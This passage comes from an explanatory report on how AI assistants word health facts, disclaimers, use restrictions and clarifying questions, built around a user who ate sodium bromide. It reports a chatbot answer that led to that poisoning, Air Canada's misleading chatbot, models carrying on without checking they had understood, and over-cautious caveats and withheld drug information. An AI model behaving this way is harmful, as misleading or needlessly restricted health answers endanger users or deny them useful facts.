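Referrals are more useful when they become more urgent as the danger increases. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave more urgent referrals for more urgent questions. About 34% of all the questions were of low urgency, compared with only 10% of those to which Claude Sonnet 4 responded with an urgent referral. A patient who received an urgent referral therefore had good reason to take it more seriously than an ordinary suggestion to see a doctor.

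### Legal cover or a sign of honesty

Some readers notice a disclaimer but think it is there to protect the company. One of the voice assistant users called it "Cover Yourself", and many supplement buyers similarly dismissed the FDA's notice as a legal formality.

A chatbot's disclaimer may not protect the company much. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The decision did not depend on a disclaimer, but it suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot tells people.

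Other readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the answer more. One of Todkar's respondents felt more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. A participant in the voice assistant study liked the disclaimer and found the product more credible for having one, because "real companies always have a disclaimer", but also took it as a reminder to get more information if things became serious.

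Another participant in the same study had the opposite reaction and found the advice more credible without the disclaimer. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies might be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust, because people will worry less about false medical advice. Individual comments and one expert's opinion can't show which reaction is more common.

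### The case for and against keeping them

The best argument for a disclaimer or referral is that an assistant can include one without knowing what is wrong with its answer. To write a specific warning such as "not in food", it has to know that the substance is poisonous and that the user might eat it. Users often leave out important facts, as they did in the trial by Bean and colleagues, so the assistant may not know which restriction they need. A doctor or pharmacist could ask for the missing facts. If the man who ate sodium bromide had consulted one first, he would very probably have learned not to eat it.

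A disclaimer is also easy to add, and the voice assistant experiment suggests that it prompts some people to seek help. Sharma and colleagues argue that even a very accurate model is no substitute for professional care, and want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the problem is. Reis and colleagues consider a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard.

However, people may learn to ignore warnings if they see them everywhere. A warning also makes a spoken answer longer, and one participant in the voice assistant study found that it made the information more confusing. If people follow referrals, doctors may have to see many patients who could have looked after themselves at home. Developers might also treat the disclaimer as a sufficient safeguard and put less effort into correcting dangerous answers.

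The experiments showed little sign of harm from disclaimers and occasional benefits, so they don't justify removing them. But they also give no reason to rely on a disclaimer when the assistant has identified a specific danger. Denecke and Gabarron recommend matching the warning to the symptom and including an action the person can take. In one of their chest pain examples, the chatbot warns of a possible heart attack and tells the user to call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room immediately. It also says that its advice does not replace medical care, but a reader who skipped that sentence would still know what to do.

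## How an assistant can state that a fact holds only for another use

Suppose a user says he wants to stop eating table salt and asks what can replace the chloride in it. An assistant that has information that sodium bromide is poisonous can give more than a general disclaimer. The table shows six ways to handle bromide in the answer and which step each one fixes: noticing, understanding, applying or acting. Nobody has compared these wordings in an experiment, so the last column gives the most closely related evidence.

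| Approach | Wording | Step it repairs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague restriction | "Bromide can replace chloride for other purposes, such as cleaning." | Understanding, slightly | Only argued |
| Explicit exclusion | "Bromide can replace chloride for cleaning. Do not eat it." | Understanding and applying | Borrowed from medicine labels |
| Exclusion with reason and consequence | "Do not eat it. It is poisonous, builds up in the body over weeks and can cause hallucinations." | Acting | Borrowed from labels and safety warnings |
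| Exclusion before the fact | "Do not use sodium bromide in place of table salt. Bromide can replace chloride only for uses such as cleaning." | Noticing | Borrowed for the position of warnings on products, only argued for the order of sentences |
| Safe alternative, no bromide | "Your body needs chloride. To eat less salt, season food with herbs, lemon juice or vinegar." | All four, because there is no restriction to miss | Only argued |
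| Question about purpose | "Do you want something to eat, or is this for cleaning or chemistry?" | Applying | Direct evidence about questions in AI chats, but not about health |

### Rewriting the bromide answer

Dropping "likely" from the original sentence makes the restriction firm, but this helps only a little because "other purposes" is still as vague as "external" on a medicine label.

"Do not eat it" names what the reader plans to do, so the reader doesn't have to infer the warning. The best support comes from medicine labels, where plain language cut misreadings by about half, although those patients were explaining warnings, not choosing what to eat. However, a reader who thinks "it" means the cleaning product might still see nothing wrong with buying pure sodium bromide. "Do not use sodium bromide in place of table salt" avoids this by naming both the substance and the use.

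A reader who understands an exclusion may still dismiss it as official caution. Naming the consequence helps because he then needs less confidence in the warning to act on it. Stating the time scale also helps, because sodium bromide tastes like salt, and someone who tried a little would probably feel fine and might conclude that the warning was exaggerated. "Builds up in the body over weeks" explains in advance why feeling fine at first doesn't show that it is safe. The word "poisonous" is useful because some patients missed the "not" in short negative instructions, and a reader who takes in only one word of the warning is safer with "poisonous" than with "eat".

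Putting the exclusion first should help people who skim or who stop reading once they have a usable answer. The position of the warning on the filing cabinet made a large difference, but that depended on where people looked while using the cabinet. The order of two sentences may matter much less. It can also be awkward to open with a warning against a chemical the reader has never heard of.

Leaving bromide out avoids the awkwardness. A good alternative can protect the reader even if he finds bromide somewhere else. The earlier formula gave doing nothing a value of zero, so bromide only had to be better than that. If the reader has an alternative worth *a*, he will choose bromide only when

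(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *h* > *a*

which means when

*p* < (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *h*).

With *b* = 1 and *h* = 2, as before, an alternative worth 0.8 lowers the threshold from 33% to about 7%. In the earlier example, the reader still ate the bromide after the qualifier because he put the chance of harm at only 23%. Even without learning anything new about bromide, he would now use the lemon juice instead.

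The alternative has to serve the goal he actually has. Herbs are worth little to someone who is set on removing chloride, so the answer should first explain that his body needs it. And because this reader is searching for a chloride substitute, he could easily come across bromide in a chemistry source, where nobody will warn him about eating it. For him, the best answer probably combines several of the approaches:

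> Your body needs chloride, so you shouldn't try to replace it. To eat less salt, you can season food with herbs, lemon juice or vinegar. You may see sodium bromide listed as a substitute for sodium chloride, but you should never use it in food. It is poisonous, builds up in the body over weeks and can cause hallucinations.

This takes more than fifty words, and most of them would be wasted on someone who wanted to clean a hot tub.

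### Asking what the fact is for

An assistant that does not know the user's purpose can ask for it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 adults that such questions affect how people treat the answer that follows.

Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three fixed requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, and its answer followed their choices. The other half got an answer straight away. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so that each person saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke a single requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend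 a self-install lock with a two-week delivery time.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
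| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the fault. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly either.

The questions made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was correct or faulty. People accepted correct answers 1.6 times as often as faulty ones without the questions and 1.5 times as often with them, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

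Most of the extra acceptance of faulty answers came when the fault was in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere, and they named the fault less often (23% compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that a completed exchange makes the matter feel settled. The answer also matched what the participant had just asked for, which may have made it look well considered. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

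Asking what a salt substitute is for helps only if the answer that follows is right. If an assistant asks whether the substitute is for food, hears that it is, and then suggests something poisonous, the user may trust the suggestion more because the assistant asked. If people accept 52% of faulty answers after a question and 39% without one, asking reduces the number they accept only if it cuts the share of faulty answers by more than a quarter. An assistant that is wrong 20% of the time without asking would have to be wrong less than 15% of the time after asking. For bromide, asking about purpose could plausibly cut errors by much more than that, since the right answer is completely different when the substitute is for food.

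The experiment differs from a health conversation in several ways. Participants had no personal stake in the plans, and the assistant asked what they preferred, not what they would use something for. They could also find every fault by comparing the answer with a list of requirements on the same screen, whereas someone who has never heard of bromism has no such list. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error, even though they could check the sources.

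At the end of the experiment, participants said whether they had noticed each fault. Those who had identified it accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Participants were recalling their suspicions afterwards, and some may have claimed one to avoid embarrassment. Still, an explicit exclusion identifies the problem, while a hedge at best leaves the reader with a vague suspicion.

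Assistants may not ask users about context often enough. Zheng and colleagues report that assistants increasingly ask, but also cite research in which language models did far less than people to make sure they had understood the other person, and tended to carry on as if they had. The two retests of ChatGPT fit either description, since it asked about context in only one. The British trial of medical chatbots showed that users can't be relied on to supply the missing context themselves.

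### Whether models can tell what their sentences imply

To decide whether a fact needs an exclusion, an assistant has to predict what the reader will infer from it. Research on implicature in language models has mostly tested whether models understand what other speakers imply, which is a slightly different skill.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test for the bromide sentence. It uses 271 examples in which one remark implies something and a later remark weakens or withdraws it. In one, somebody asks "Do you need help with anything?" and the reply is that a third person was looking for help with a task, which implies that the asker could go and help. The person who replied then adds, "Though they must be done by now."

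The bromide sentence has the same shape, with the mention of bromide as the first remark and the qualifier as the second.

The researchers asked models whether the implied belief was true, before and after the second remark, and compared their answers with ratings from people. The table shows how often people and the best-scoring model succeeded on invented exchanges, which were two-line dialogues written for research, and on real ones, which came from recorded telephone calls.

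| Task | Invented: people | Invented: best model | Real: people | Real: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise what the first remark implies | 91% | 81% | 78% | 60% |
| Recognise it, then lower belief in it after the second remark | 90% | 76% | 72% | 40% |

Models did as well as people on some other types of implicature, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". But two models got every example of that type right without seeing the remark, so they may have been relying on a familiar pattern. In real conversations, what a remark implies depends much more on the situation, and all but one of the models in the main comparison did worse than chance at recognising what was implied.

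After an irrelevant remark in the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its earlier judgment 96% of the time. When the remark should have weakened the belief, the model succeeded on only 32% of the examples. Models did better when the second remark explicitly denied the implied belief, but in most cases they still fell short of a perfect score.

There were only 50 real conversations, and newer models may do better. The questions also differed from those in a health chat, where the subject is explicit and the assistant can draw on much of chemistry and medicine. A model might fail to infer from a stranger's phone call that he plays golf near his home, yet still predict correctly that a dieter will eat what it recommends.

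Predicting what a reader will conclude is also a different skill from understanding a speaker, because a writer must imagine someone who lacks the writer's own knowledge. An assistant that knows a lot about bromide poisoning may, for that reason, write a sentence that is clear only to people who also know the subject. None of these tests measured this kind of prediction. Researchers could measure it by having a model predict what readers will conclude from its own answer, then comparing the prediction with what real readers conclude.

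Models can respond better to what users leave unsaid when prompted to consider it. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) divided the implied purpose of a message into seeking information, seeking direction and expressing a feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is an implied request for guidance. People rated answers as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt made the implied purpose explicit. In a follow-up, people also chose those answers more often than ordinary ones.

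When a man planning his meals asks "What can chloride be replaced with?", he is asking for direction, even though the question looks like a request for information. He will probably act on the answer. An assistant that made this distinction before writing would be more likely to leave bromide out. But participants in these experiments judged relevance and quality, and an answer can seem highly relevant while recommending something harmful.

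As a safeguard, the model could list what the user is likely to do after reading a draft answer, before sending it. For the bromide sentence, the list should include "buy sodium bromide and put it on food". The idea is untested, and a model that is poor at recognising implicatures might leave out the dangerous entry. But it replaces a difficult question about what a sentence implies with a more concrete one about what the user will do.

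### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to unstated needs. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organised the new version around five values, including minimising harm and being honest. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

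According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of what a model does, while honesty includes being truthful about what it is uncertain about. Honesty calls for a hedge when the model is uncertain, and minimising harm can call for a use restriction even when it is not. In the bromide case, a model could be honest without any qualifier, because the chemistry is true. Minimising harm calls for a warning if a user's decision to eat bromide counts as a foreseeable consequence of the answer.

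The new version of the Model Spec also covers needs that the user has not expressed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, quotes a passage under which GPT should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more deliberately. GPT can raise such points but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. On this approach, an assistant should warn the dieter that bromide is poisonous and that his body needs chloride, then let him decide what to eat. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should ask for clarification where necessary or offer safer alternatives.

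A new subsection on context explains how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what the user wants. If the man had been discussing his diet with ChatGPT for weeks, it might not need to ask what the substitute was for.

OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in the same update, which leaves more of the wording to the model. The examples may not help much with difficult cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers. OpenAI mentions, for instance, a user who might regret sending an angry email. Most people can foresee that regret, but recognizing the danger in a list of chloride substitutes takes some knowledge of chemistry.

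The document also describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, which is not always what they do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes the company's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". In it, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to share relevant information by default. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and unrequested lecturing as failures of over-caution.

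These principles can conflict when someone asks about chloride without giving any context. A warning about food might meet a need the person didn't state, or it might be a needless caveat, so whether to include it depends on who is asking.

### When the same exclusion is clutter

Suppose a chemist writes that she has an organic chloride salt and asks which other negative ions could replace the chloride. A good answer might list bromide, nitrate and perchlorate, and note how each would change the salt's solubility.

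The warning "Do not eat it" would add nothing to this answer, because she doesn't intend to eat any of the ions. If only bromide had the warning, a reader who assumed it was there for a reason might wrongly infer that bromide is more dangerous than the others. To prevent this, the assistant would have to attach the same warning to every ion, which would make the list hard to read.

She does need a different warning. Perchlorate salts of organic ions can explode when heated or struck, so the answer should include that warning next to perchlorate, worded as carefully as the bromide warning had to be for the dieter. Even an expert chemist may be glad of the reminder if she has never worked with perchlorates.

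Giving both people the full set of warnings would protect neither very well. People tend to stop noticing warnings that seldom apply to them, and the chemist might skip the line about explosions because it came after three about eating. Questions and warnings can also sound condescending. A pharmacist who first has to explain why she wants to know a drug's maximum dose may go to another source next time, possibly a worse one.

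If an assistant guesses who the user is and answers accordingly, it can deprive people of useful facts. In the mental health audit, models suggested the approved drug for binge-eating disorder much less often to patients than to clinicians, though some of those patients might have wanted to discuss it with a doctor. And if models judge people by their writing style, a doctor who types casually on a phone could get the answer meant for patients.

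Asking avoids the guess but delays the answer. The delay bothered few people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Participants rated the effort of answering the questions at 2.8 on a seven-point scale and the usefulness of each question at about 8 out of 10. But the researchers had screened the questions for quality, and each one offered two options to choose from. An open question such as "Can you tell me more about your situation?" takes longer to answer. In an emergency, even a short question can come too early. Someone whose child has just swallowed a chemical needs to know whom to call before the assistant asks which chemical it was.

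An assistant can reduce this drawback by saying which use the fact doesn't cover and asking about the reader's purpose in the same reply. "Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning uses, but it is poisonous to eat. What do you need it for?" gives the chemist a partial answer at once. It also protects a dieter who never replies, which ChatGPT's first answer in the 404 Media test did not do.

### A proposed decision rule

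The choice between these options depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely the reader is to apply the fact to the wrong use, and how much a question would inconvenience them. The following rule is an untested proposal.

Let *q* be the probability that the reader will put the fact to the harmful use if the answer contains no exclusion, and let *h* be the harm if that happens. Measure both harm and inconvenience in units of one unnecessary warning, so that an exclusion costs 1. Suppose that a question costs 5, that a clear exclusion stops 80% of the readers who would otherwise have come to harm, and that a question followed by a suitable answer stops 95%. The expected cost of each option is then

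- fact alone: *q* × *h*
- fact with exclusion: 0.2 × *q* × *h* + 1
- question first: 0.05 × *q* × *h* + 5.

The next table treats one case of bromide poisoning as 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary warning. The lowest harm in each row is in bold.

| Person asking what can replace chloride | *q* | Fact alone | With exclusion | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chemist who has described her salt | 1 in 100,000 | **0.1** | 1.0 | 5.0 |
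| Someone who has given no context | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | **3** | 5.5 |
| Someone who has been asking about salt in meals | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 201 | **55** |

On these figures, the exclusion is worth including if more than one reader in 8,000 would otherwise eat the bromide, and a question becomes the better choice at about one in 375. For a mild harm such as a stained shirt, with *h* = 10, an exclusion is worth including only when *q* is above 12.5%, and a question is never the best choice.

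In words, the proposed rule is:

1. If the user has made clear that they intend the harmful use, leave the fact out and answer the need behind the question. Name the danger as well if they have mentioned the substance or are likely to come across it.
2. If the harm is severe and the wrong use is plausible, ask about the purpose, and include the exclusion in the same reply.
3. If the harm is severe but the wrong use is unlikely, give the fact with an explicit exclusion and its consequence, and don't ask.
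4. If the harm is mild or the wrong use is very improbable, give the fact without an exclusion, unless a mild harm is likely enough to justify a few words.

An assistant can only estimate *q*, and research on implicature suggests that its estimates may be poor. When the harm is severe, the rule works even if the estimate is far off. If the true value of *q* for someone who gives no context is 1 in 1,000 and the assistant estimates 1 in 5,000, it will still include the exclusion. Underestimating the harm, *h*, by a similar factor would not change that choice either, because the rule depends only on the product of *q* and *h*.

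Nobody has measured the 80% or the 95%, so they are the weakest part of the calculation. The figure for questions may be too high if being asked makes people check the answer less. If a clear exclusion stopped 95% of readers by itself, a question would add only delay. If it stopped just 40%, the assistant should start asking when about one reader in 1,400 would otherwise eat the bromide.
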